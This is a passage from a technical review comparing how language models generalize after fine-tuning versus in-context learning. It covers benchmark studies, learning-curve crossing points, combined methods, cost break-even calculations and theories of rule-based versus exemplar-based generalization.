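These inferences also depend on prior knowledge. The food question requires two hops, but only the link from the code name to Paris is new, because the model learned about French food in pretraining. This matches Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama could sometimes combine a new fact with an old one, but not two new ones. In Treutlein and colleagues' function task, the model even succeeded at a reversal, working out the input from the output after training only in the other direction. They suggest that this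 worked because the model already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing in pretraining links an invented celebrity to an invented film.

Larger models usually do better, though the evidence is uneven. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of those tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage came from better inference. The chatbot scores also rose with model size, but smaller models were worse at the chatbots' tasks even when the prompt included the descriptions.

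The inferences can also be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and attribute both correct generalization and hallucination after fine-tuning to the same tendency to associate concepts that occur together. If everyone from one town in the training data happens to play chess, a model may infer that a newcomer to the town plays chess too. A developer who fine-tunes on scattered documents should therefore test for unsupported inferences like this one.

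## Benchmark results on tasks learned from examples

Developers often have labeled examples of a task, such as customer messages that staff have sorted by topic, rather than a set of facts. To get a model to label new items, they can put the examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Many studies have compared the two methods on public benchmarks, and each new study design usually fixed one flaw in an earlier design but left another in place.

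### A small tuned model against GPT-3

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. They used as many examples per dataset as Brown and colleagues had put in GPT-3's prompt, between 20 and 70. The nine datasets covered sentence completion, inference, pronouns and word meaning. The median accuracies were:

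| Model | Use of the examples | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0, 11B | Fine-tuning | 72.4% |
| T0, 11B | None | 66.9% |
| GPT-3, 175B | In the prompt | 66.6% |
| T5, 11B (the model T0 was built from) | In the prompt | 49.6% |

Fine-tuning also did better than in-context learning on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each. A fine-tuned T0 scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for the human baseline. RAFT's test labels are secret, and Liu and colleagues used the same training settings for every task, so they could not have tuned the settings to the test.

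This design used the same number of examples for both methods but different models. T0's developers had already trained it on many other tasks written as prompts, and without any examples it did as well as GPT-3 did with dozens. Fine-tuning raised T0's score by 5.5 points from that level. T0 is also a poor model for testing in-context learning, because it did worse with examples in its prompt than without them.

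Part of the gain came from training for the way the test was scored. Liu and colleagues added two loss terms that lower the probability of wrong options and correct for option length. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without them. Prompting has no equivalent of these terms, so the result is good evidence that the method works as a whole, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning gets more out of 50 examples than prompting does.

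### Robustness in question answering

Liu and colleagues took the training and test items for each task from the same dataset, while Awadalla and colleagues took them from different datasets. Awadalla and colleagues adapted more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested the models on 15 other question-answering datasets, drawn from sources such as Reddit, Amazon reviews, school exams and medical articles.

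Models that do well on SQuAD also tend to do well elsewhere, so a raw score on the other datasets mixes robustness with general skill. Awadalla and colleagues separated them with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = s_out − β(s_in)

Here s_in is the model's score on SQuAD and s_out is its average score on the other datasets. The function β is a trend fitted to fully fine-tuned models, and it gives the typical s_out for such a model with the same SQuAD score. A positive result means that the model's score drops less than expected when the questions change.

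Models that learned from examples in the prompt were well above the trend. But the best of them did only about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, which scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. "More robust" here means a smaller drop from SQuAD to the other datasets, so prompting would not necessarily give better answers to questions about Amazon reviews, for example.

The advantage also depended on which new dataset was used. On newer Wikipedia articles, hardly any model lost accuracy. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, prompted models were no more robust than the other models, except for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT.

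Two confounds remained. Some prompted models were much larger than the fine-tuned models of the same type. The prompted models had also seen only a few SQuAD examples, while many fine-tuned models had trained on the whole dataset. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference in robustness, because models fine-tuned on a few examples in prompt form were also more robust than those fine-tuned on the whole dataset. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

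### Spurious cues with matched models

A model can do worse on new data because it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the right label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples from sentence-inference tasks such as MNLI. Words such as "no" and "never" often appear in sentence pairs labeled as contradictions, and a model may also rely on how many words the two sentences share.

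The HANS dataset tests whether a model relies on shared words to decide if one sentence follows from another. "The banker thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The banker was thanked by the lawyer", although every word of it appears there. Mosbach and colleagues used a subset in which half of the pairs are of this kind and the conclusion does follow in the other half. A model that answers yes whenever the words overlap therefore scores 50%.

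Mosbach and colleagues gave seven OPT models 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, either in the prompt or for 40 epochs of fine-tuning, and tested them on HANS. This removed the differences in model, size and number of examples that had confounded earlier comparisons. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on HANS in percentage points, with a minus sign where in-context learning was ahead. It depends on whether they chose the checkpoint by its score on the original dataset or on HANS:

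| Model size | RTE examples, chosen on RTE | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning did better than prompting however the experimenter picked the checkpoint, mainly because most of the prompted models stayed near 50% accuracy. At 30 billion, which method did better depends on how the checkpoint is picked. Picking it by HANS performance gives fine-tuning information about the test that the prompt doesn't contain. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS examples were enough to identify a good checkpoint, and many developers could realistically get that many. But that is three times the number of training examples, and a fair comparison would let the prompted model use them too.

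The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion parameters, both in-domain and out-of-domain, is therefore too strong. With checkpoints chosen on MNLI, fine-tuning tied with in-context learning on HANS and scored 6 points lower on MNLI. The abstract's claim that the two approaches generalize similarly fits the evidence better. In a repeat with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning on RTE scored 0 to 8 points higher on HANS than in-context learning with models of the same size.

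Both methods were also unstable. With MNLI examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS. Its best run reached 72.3%, but only 4 of the 10 sets of examples gave good results. Accuracy on HANS sometimes changed dramatically during a fine-tuning run.

A third task, recognizing duplicate questions, was not very informative. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and the largest prompted model averaged 42%, also below that baseline.

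Fine-tuning does not always make a model rely on spurious cues. Mosbach and colleagues' larger models became more accurate on HANS with more training examples, up to the 128 they tried. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained models on synthetic tasks with spurious correlations of 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation, and no training method was best on every task. They did not compare training with prompting, so their results don't show which handles spurious correlations better.

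### Implicit patterns

The tasks in Yin and colleagues' study contain a shortcut that nobody points out to the model. In one, the model has to calculate expressions such as

(2 + 3) + (−1 − 4 + 5) × (10 + 6 + 2 − 8)

The middle bracket is always zero, so the model can ignore everything after the first bracket. The other tasks contain a similar shortcut in computer code, Boolean formulas and lists of connected cities. Yin and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in-context learning did better than fine-tuning in 24 of the 28 comparisons.

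Fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning in four cases, all on the expressions task. Yi-6B scored 88.2% after fine-tuning and 48.2% in context, and the three Qwen models scored 21 to 38 points higher after fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues incorrectly describe these advantages as slight and limited to Qwen models, when they were large and included Yi-6B. Their claim that in-context learning is better at finding hidden patterns holds for at most three of their tasks.

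Ghosh and colleagues' objection that the training was too short can be raised against those three results, and the scores support it. In 7 of the 28 cases, fine-tuning left the model less accurate than it had been before any training. Qwen1.5-7B fell from 71.9% to 41.7% on the Boolean formulas, which is worse than guessing between true and false. A model trained properly on 1,600 examples should not do worse than before, even if it missed the shortcut. The results suggest that the training was poor, but they don't show whether more epochs would have fixed it or whether the learning rate or answer format caused the problem.

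Yin and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on problems from a different distribution, such as expressions of a different length. On arithmetic, the model scored 32.1% after fine-tuning and 34.5% in context. On Boolean formulas, it scored 0.1% after fine-tuning and 24.7% in context. Always answering "True" would normally score far above 0.1%, so the fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Fine-tuning it on the new kind of formula raised its score only to 12.4%. The low scores look more like a fault in the training than a failure to transfer.

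In another, more informative test, they removed the shortcut from the test problems, for example by changing the middle bracket so that it no longer equaled zero. This made the shortcut a spurious cue, so a model that had learned to ignore the rest of the expression would get the answer wrong. Prompted models generally handled this better than fine-tuned ones. This is the study's clearest evidence in favor of in-context learning, although the doubts about the training apply here too.

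### Thousands of examples in the prompt

These comparisons used short prompts, partly because older models could not accept long ones. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used versions of Llama-2-7B with larger context windows and put up to 2,000 examples in the prompt. The models sorted questions and user requests into categories in five tasks, which had between 6 and 151 categories each. One task, Banking-77, has 77 categories of bank query, such as "lost or stolen card".

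Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched it, even with more data. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the task with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

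Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs, so the objection that training was too short does not apply here. They also chose the best checkpoint by its test accuracy, which they acknowledge favors fine-tuning. This makes the cases where in-context learning did better more convincing.

But the fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage. Bertsch and colleagues replaced the part of the model that predicts words with a classifier that has one output per category. They initialized each output from only the first token of the category's name, so the outputs for categories whose names begin with the same word started out identical. The prompted model could read the full names. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a newly initialized classifier did worse than fine-tuning the model to answer in words, at least with 16 examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write out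 "lost or stolen card" might therefore need fewer examples than these results suggest.

Bertsch and colleagues think that long prompts help mainly because the model can find similar examples in them. They tested this by splitting the examples into blocks that the model processed separately, while still letting it look at all the examples when it answered. On Banking-77, the model kept 95% of its accuracy with blocks of 50 examples. If the explanation is right, in-context learning should help less when new items resemble none of the examples. Their experiments can't confirm that, because the test items always came from the same dataset as the examples.

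### Classification and text generation

Nearly all of these tasks have short answers, often from a fixed list. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) also includes text generation tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples for two epochs and compared it with the original model given one to seven examples in its prompt.

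| Task | Training dataset | New datasets | Better on the new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizing | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | In context |
| Writing questions | Socialqa | Tweetqa, Sciqa | In context |
| Judging sentiment | Amazon | SST2, Yelp | About equal |
| Detecting paraphrases | Paws | QQP, STS-B | Fine-tuning |
| Inference | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on test items from the training dataset or a similar one, except at judging sentiment. The training that helped a model summarize articles like those in XSum also made it worse at summarizing scientific papers and other news articles.

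Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because the possible labels stay the same, while a new text-generation dataset can require very different output. For example, XSum summaries are one sentence long and CNN/DailyMail summaries are several, so a model fine-tuned on XSum that keeps writing one sentence will lose points under ROUGE-L, even if the sentence is accurate. Some of the apparent damage from fine-tuning may therefore be a difference in style that a clear instruction could correct.

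Fine-tuning had thousands more examples than in-context learning, which could explain why it won on classification. It lost on text generation despite the extra examples, so that result is harder to dismiss, though the training settings could still be responsible. The learning rate was 0.002, 200 times the rate Mosbach and colleagues used, and a high rate can damage abilities that a lower one would preserve.

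Fine-tuning did more damage when the task itself changed. Models fine-tuned on classification scored almost zero when asked to write summaries or questions, because they mostly produced labels. This was partly because all the tasks' prompts began with the same symbols. When Yang and colleagues changed this, the model fine-tuned on sentiment could summarize again, though it still could not write questions. Fine-tuning on text generation generally did little harm to classification.

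Yang and colleagues reduced the harm to text generation by including one or two solved examples in each training prompt. This did not help with classification, perhaps because the model learned to copy labels from the examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a similar problem in translation and in turning questions into database queries or other formal representations. When the examples in training prompts closely resembled the item to be answered, models became more likely to copy and did worse on items with no close match. Models trained with random examples gained little from related examples after training. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training prompts avoided both problems.

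### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found clearer limits to the benefit of adding examples to a prompt. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rose, then leveled off and fell sharply beyond 900 examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, dropped from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Bertsch and colleagues saw a significant drop on almost none of their datasets, so the effect probably depends on the task and model.

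In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Banking-77 stopped improving at 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Reordering the examples still changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Choosing the examples in each category that most resembled the query gave 83.4% accuracy with one example per category, but 67.4% with 70.

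The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. With Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were:

| Task | No examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting information (FDA) | 39.7% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 48.0% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

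The four examples probably showed the model how to format its answers, since the test required an exact match. They were hardly enough to teach it school science. A large gain from a prompt can therefore come from the answer format, which a fine-tuned model would also learn.

Differences in how studies restrict answers may also explain a large gap in results on Banking-77. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training scored 33.9% with 3,850 examples in Upasani and colleagues' study, while older Llama-2 models scored 82% to 88% with fewer examples in Bertsch and colleagues' study. Bertsch and colleagues allowed only valid category names as answers, and found that accuracy was lower without this restriction, especially with many categories. Experimenters should apply the same restriction to in-context learning and fine-tuning.

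*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) also casts doubt on the idea that in-context learning is naturally robust. After a large set of experiments that accounted for memorization, pretraining and prompt wording, de Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but has a limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks. Models picked up regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in distribution, particularly when the prompt contained written reasoning.

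These results don't show that fine-tuning would have done better, and some recent comparisons have the same confounds as earlier ones. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), small fine-tuned models beat much larger prompted ones on most tasks in Maltese, but the prompts contained at most one example, and some of the small models specialized in Maltese. The result is useful for choosing a system for Maltese today, but it is weak evidence about how in-context learning compares with fine-tuning.

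Better-matched comparisons still give mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two methods performed equally well on altered grammars, but fine-tuning did better on a new genre of MNLI. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), in-context learning had almost stopped improving at 16 examples on simple tasks such as giving antonyms, while fine-tuning was still improving at 32. Which method does better can therefore depend on the number of examples.

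For classification, the evidence does not show that either in-context learning or fine-tuning generally transfers better to new data. For text generation, Yang and colleagues' results are a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on other kinds of input before using it, even if it does well on its own test set. The largest model in the matched comparisons had 30 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so results may well differ for current models.

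| Study | Models | Examples | Epochs | Change between training and test | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | T0 11B fine-tuned, GPT-3 175B prompted | 20–70 for both | About 200 (1,000 steps) | None | Fine-tuning |
| Awadalla and colleagues | More than 350, from 11M to 175B | A few in the prompt, up to all of SQuAD for fine-tuning | 2–5 on full data, 10 or more on small sets | SQuAD to 15 other datasets | In context on robustness, about equal on best score |
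| Mosbach and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 30B | 16 for both | 40 | MNLI or RTE to HANS | Fine-tuning at 6.7B and 13B, depends on the checkpoint at 30B |
| Yin and colleagues | Seven models, 0.5B to 7B | Up to 32 in the prompt, 1,600 for fine-tuning | 1 | None in the main test | In context in 24 of 28 cases |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Up to 2,000 in the prompt, more for fine-tuning | 30 | None | In context with few examples, often full fine-tuning with many more |
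| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1–7 in the prompt, 2,000–6,000 for fine-tuning | 2 | New datasets for the same task | In context on text generation, fine-tuning equal or better on classification |

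## How many examples each needs, what each costs, and using both

Benchmark results conflict on whether in-context learning or fine-tuning transfers better to new data. Results more consistently show that in-context learning is stronger with a handful of examples, and that fine-tuning keeps improving after in-context learning has leveled off. A developer can measure how many examples fine-tuning needs to outperform in-context learning on a particular task, then work out which method is cheaper for the number of questions users will ask.

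### Drawing the two learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's score against the number of examples it gets. To plot the curves for in-context learning and fine-tuning, an experimenter takes random sets of, say, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples, gives each set to both methods, and scores the methods on the same test items. Using several random sets of each size shows how much of the difference between the methods is due to chance.

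Each method may use only the examples in its set, even for choosing settings. Fine-tuning on 30 examples with a learning rate chosen on 1,000 others uses 1,030 examples in total. The prompt doesn't have to contain the whole set, because extra examples can lower accuracy.

Suppose that prompting leads by a points with n₁ examples, and fine-tuning leads by b points with n₂. If the gap changes steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, the curves cross at

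n* = n₁ × (n₂/n₁)^(a/(a+b))

This is only an estimate, and it is a poor one when either lead is no larger than the measurement error.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and both on 23 tasks

Bornschein and colleagues drew such curves for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for the best language models of 2022. In one task, the model must determine whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. The researchers compared prompting alone, fine-tuning alone, and a combination of the two. In the combined method, they fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained solved examples, and they also put examples from the training set in the prompt at test time.

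The average accuracies for three sizes of Gemma-2 were:

| Method | Examples | 2B | 9B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting alone | 30 | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 30 | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Both | 30 | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| Prompting alone | About 150 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning alone | About 150 | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both | About 150 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

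Prompting gained nothing from the extra 120 examples. By the formula above, fine-tuning overtakes prompting at about 60 examples for the smallest model, 45 for the middle one and 41 for the largest. Bornschein and colleagues also report that fine-tuning often overtakes prompting between 10 and 100 examples.

The point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting also depends on the fine-tuning method. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.1% using LoRA and 52.8% using full fine-tuning. Prompting scored 57.1%, so LoRA overtakes it before 30 examples.

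Combining in-context learning with fine-tuning matched or beat the better of the two alone in nearly every case. With about 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model using both also beat a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 76.6%. On 11 other language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the combination beat the better single method by 3 to 7 points.

Part of the lead over fine-tuning alone probably comes from the answer format. The experimenters gave no instructions, so a model without examples in its prompt had to learn from training alone what an answer looks like. On a task of choosing which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order, the smallest model averaged 1.4% during fine-tuning. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of its answers were almost certainly invalid. With examples in its prompt, it averaged 85.2%. A one-line instruction might have narrowed the gap.

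The benefit varied between tasks. In one, the model reads 20 zeros and ones and labels each digit "Even" or "Odd". The prompted 27-billion-parameter model barely reached 2% with 300 examples, while fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples and the combination with about 30. For English-to-Kurdish translation, the combination was only marginally better than prompting. For translation from Kurdish or Bemba into English, both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting, perhaps because training interfered with a skill the model already had.

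A check on Qwen3 models is less convincing. When judging whether sports statements were plausible, a 1.7-billion-parameter model using both methods scored 58%, while a prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored about 47%. Guessing should score about 50%, so neither model had learned much.

The models also had to answer immediately. A strong current model that reasons in writing might need few or no examples for many of these tasks, although reasoning did not help the Qwen3 models.

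### Crossing points in other studies

In other studies, the number of examples at which fine-tuning catches up with prompting ranges from a dozen to thousands. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), a prompted Qwen2.5-3B clearly beat two fine-tuning methods at sorting questions and news stories, but mainly with three or fewer examples per category. The tasks had four to six categories, so that is at most 18 examples in total. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000.

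*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compares language models given examples in their prompts with conventional statistical models trained on the same kind of table. On 15 of 18 datasets, the prompted model's predictions improved more slowly than the trained model's as examples were added. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples.

Choosing better examples can considerably change the point at which fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) chose examples with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Fifty examples chosen this way were as useful as 250 random ones, and 250 were as useful as 1,000 random ones. A developer who compares fine-tuning with prompts that use random examples may therefore switch to fine-tuning too early.

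### Choosing settings with little data

Bornschein and colleagues chose settings with their prequential method, in which the model predicts each example before training on it. In the combined version, it works as follows for each new example:

1. Put a random selection of earlier examples in the prompt and have the model answer the new one.
2. Record whether the answer was right.
3. Take between 1 and 15 gradient steps on the new example, each with a new selection of earlier examples in the prompt.

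The researchers ran this procedure for each combination of three learning rates and five step counts, and kept the one with the best average score. Trying all 15 combinations takes 99 gradient steps per example, or 14,850 steps for 150 examples.

The average includes predictions from early in training, when the model had seen only a few examples. It can therefore favor a setting that learns quickly over one that performs better in the end. Chlon and Huang note that learning curves can cross, so the choice of setting for a given number of examples should be based on predictions made at about that number, averaged over several orderings of the examples.

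The choice of settings matters less for the combined method than for fine-tuning alone. When Bornschein and colleagues used one setting for all 23 tasks, the combined method's accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points, compared with up to 9.5 for fine-tuning alone. A developer who can't search for the best settings therefore has a good reason to combine fine-tuning with in-context learning.

### The price of combining them

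With the combined method, the developer pays for a training run and also pays to process examples with every question. The training sequences are longer too, because each contains several examples. But the prompts can be short, since on eight of the tasks most of the gain came from the first example in the prompt, and examples beyond about the fifth added little or nothing. The combination may reduce the total cost if it lets the developer use a smaller model.

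The examples in the training prompts also affect how the model later uses its context. *Contrast Matters* tracks this effect during training on 50,000 translation pairs. When the training prompts contained randomly chosen examples, the model made steadily less use of relevant examples as training continued. Given a very similar example in the prompt, it did worse than a model fine-tuned without any examples. This makes sense because random examples had rarely helped it during training.

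Models trained with only similar examples could copy crudely. One model had to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into Tamil. Its prompt included a translated sentence about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and the model gave that translation as its answer, even though the two sentences had little in common except Iraq.

In the mixture that avoided both problems, half of the training prompts contained random examples, a quarter contained the most similar examples, and a quarter contained random examples plus one that was likely to be similar. The researchers also inserted a paraphrase of the item, with its correct answer, into a tenth of the first two kinds of prompt. Without paraphrases in either mixture, a simpler one of all-random and all-similar prompts did just as well, so the third kind may be unnecessary. The tests used at most five examples per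 prompt and did not include classification.

Bornschein and colleagues chose their examples at random, so their models may also make poor use of closely matching examples. Ordinary fine-tuning does not always have this effect. In the translation study that used BM25, Gemma 3 27B still improved when retrieved examples were added to its prompt, even though it had already been fine-tuned on those examples with LoRA.

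### When the context is missing or wrong

A model trained with helpful information in its prompt may learn less of that information. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology, with eight short passages before each question. For some models, all eight passages supported the right answer. For others, all eight were irrelevant passages from another subject.

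The table shows the percentage-point change in results from training with relevant passages instead of irrelevant ones. The last column is the change in the gap between accuracy with supporting passages and accuracy with passages written to mislead.

| Model size | Accuracy with no passages | Gap between supporting and misleading passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | −5.4 | +42.8 |
| 1.7B | −3.6 | +25.6 |
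| 4B | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| 8B | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| 14B | −6.3 | +18.0 |

The losses in the middle column are modest, and the one for the 8-billion-parameter model is not statistically significant. They don't seem to come from the change in format, because models trained with relevant passages still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower when every model received eight irrelevant passages at test time. Other researchers have found a similar effect, called contextual shadowing, when a model trains on restatements of a fact already in its context.

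The last column is harder to interpret. The relevant passages were always correct during training, so training encouraged the models to rely on them. The comparison models had learned to ignore passages as useless, which would protect them from misleading ones. A fairer baseline would be trained with passages that are sometimes wrong.

Even so, a developer who fine-tunes a model with documents in the prompt can't count on it staying as accurate if the documents are later removed to save money. The model needs separate tests with correct documents, incorrect documents and no documents.

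### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose that a company has a 50,000-token manual and wants a model to answer questions about it. The model can read the manual with every question, or the company can fine-tune the model on it once. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the general formula for such choices:

break-even number of queries = one-time cost / saving per query

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.8-27B at $0.6975 per million tokens for reading input, $0.1395 for reading input from a cache, and $4.103 for training. A cache stores the model's earlier processing of a text, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question. Reading the manual therefore costs about 3.5 cents per query without caching and 0.7 cents with it.

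The cost of training depends on what the company counts as one run:

| Training | Tokens | Cost | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 passes over the manual | 0.5 million | $2.05 | 59 queries | 295 queries |
| 10 passes over 30 wordings of it | 15 million | $61.55 | 1,765 | 8,824 |
| The same, repeated for 15 settings | 225 million | $923.18 | 26,471 | 132,355 |

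When the training text is the manual itself, each training pass costs as much as 5.9 uncached readings of the manual or 29 cached ones, whatever its length.

The very low cost of fine-tuning in the first row may be misleading, because ten passes over the same sentences may leave the model unable to reverse or combine the facts in them. The second row is more realistic, but it leaves out the cost of writing the rewordings and testing the result. The company would also have to train again whenever the manual changed. If that happened every month, each round of training would have to break even within a month.

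Caching can cut costs even more with other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when they are read from a cache, a 40-fold difference. At those prices, reading the manual costs 40 cents without caching and 1 cent with it, which is not much more than the cached price for the far smaller Qwen model.

These figures assume that the text is already in the cache. In 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. At those rates, storing the manual for Fable 5.2 would cost 50 cents for five minutes or 80 cents for an hour. If the cache always expires before the next question, caching costs more than processing the manual without caching.

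### What a measured gain can certify

Chlon and Huang of Hassana Labs offer a way to choose between the two methods that sometimes requires running only one. It uses their formula, in which the expected gain in bits equals the information stored plus prior repair (the correction of the model's general expectations) minus decoding loss.

Decoding loss cannot be negative, so neither method's gain can exceed the sum of the first two terms. A prompt can store only what fits in the context window, and fine-tuning can store only as many bits as the trained weights hold. If one method's measured gain exceeds the other's maximum, the first method is certain to be better on average.

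For example, one experiment tested a small transformer on regression problems where repairing the prior was worth 0.37 bits. An adapter that stores 4 bits can therefore gain at most 4.37 bits, however much data it trains on. Reading 16 examples in context gained more than that, so in-context learning was certain to outperform the adapter. The gain from full fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024. With 256 examples, it exceeded the most that a 16-example context window could gain.

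The method certified a winner in 25 of 64 comparisons on this transformer, and every certified winner also won when the researchers ran the comparison. But the method requires exact values for the stored information and the prior repair, which are available for artificial problems like this one and almost never for a company's documents.

For ordinary tasks, Chlon and Huang propose a statistical test that compares the two methods on one new query after another. The experimenter can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the chance of wrongly declaring a winner below a chosen limit, such as 5%. In 64,000 simulated sequences of queries for GPT-2, the test picked the better method 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times, and reached no decision in the rest.

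The test compares one particular prompt with one particular trained model, so fine-tuning can do worse because that run was badly tuned. Scores also depend on how well-judged a model's probabilities are, not only on whether its answers are correct. On one dataset of speech sounds, a model that learns from examples in its context did better on the test than a trained model that gave slightly more correct labels. A developer who only needs the right label therefore has reason to compare accuracy as well.

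## Why weights and context generalize differently

Running both in-context learning and fine-tuning on a task shows which does better, but a developer with a new task also needs to know why they differ. Researchers have proposed several testable explanations, but none accounts for all the results so far.

### Rules and stored examples

Suppose a model sees red squares and red circles labeled "dax" and blue circles labeled "wug", and then has to label a blue square. Color alone explains all the labels, so a model that follows the simplest rule will answer "wug". A model that compares the new item with its examples should choose each label about half the time, because the blue square shares its color with the blue circles and its shape with the red squares.

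Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave this test to small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They trained the transformers from scratch on stimuli of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, so neither feature stood out. To test learning in the weights, they kept the labels fixed during training and made the prompt uninformative. To test learning from context, they first trained a model on sequences in which the labels kept changing, so it had to infer each answer from 12 examples in its prompt.

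The model that had learned the labels in its weights always followed the rule, while the model that read them from its prompt split its answers evenly between two labels. The examples also included a third label, so the researchers could distinguish this split from random guessing among all three.

Large language models behave less simply and can partly follow a rule in their prompts. Chan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model prompts with color words, shape words and nonsense labels. The model favored color from the start, so they measured how much more it relied on a feature when that feature determined the label. The increase was noticeable at 70 billion parameters, weaker at 7 billion and almost absent at 1 billion. A small transformer also learned to follow rules in its prompt when its training sequences required this. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains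 enough rule-like structure to teach large models to do the same.

Chan and colleagues did not test what language models learn in their weights, so the direct contrast comes only from small transformers. The training for in-context learning may also have encouraged comparison with examples, because the item to be labeled always belonged to a class shown in the prompt, though Chan and colleagues argue that a rule would have worked equally well in that training. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that tiny transformers memorized whatever they received through their context, but describes this as support for Chan and colleagues' account, not as an independent finding.

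An experimenter could fill the gap by fine-tuning a language model on the three labeled combinations, giving an unchanged copy the same three in its prompt, and comparing how the two models label the fourth. If fine-tuning does favor simple rules, it should help when many details of the input are irrelevant and do harm when the simplest rule that fits the training data uses a spurious cue.

### Similar accuracy, different representations

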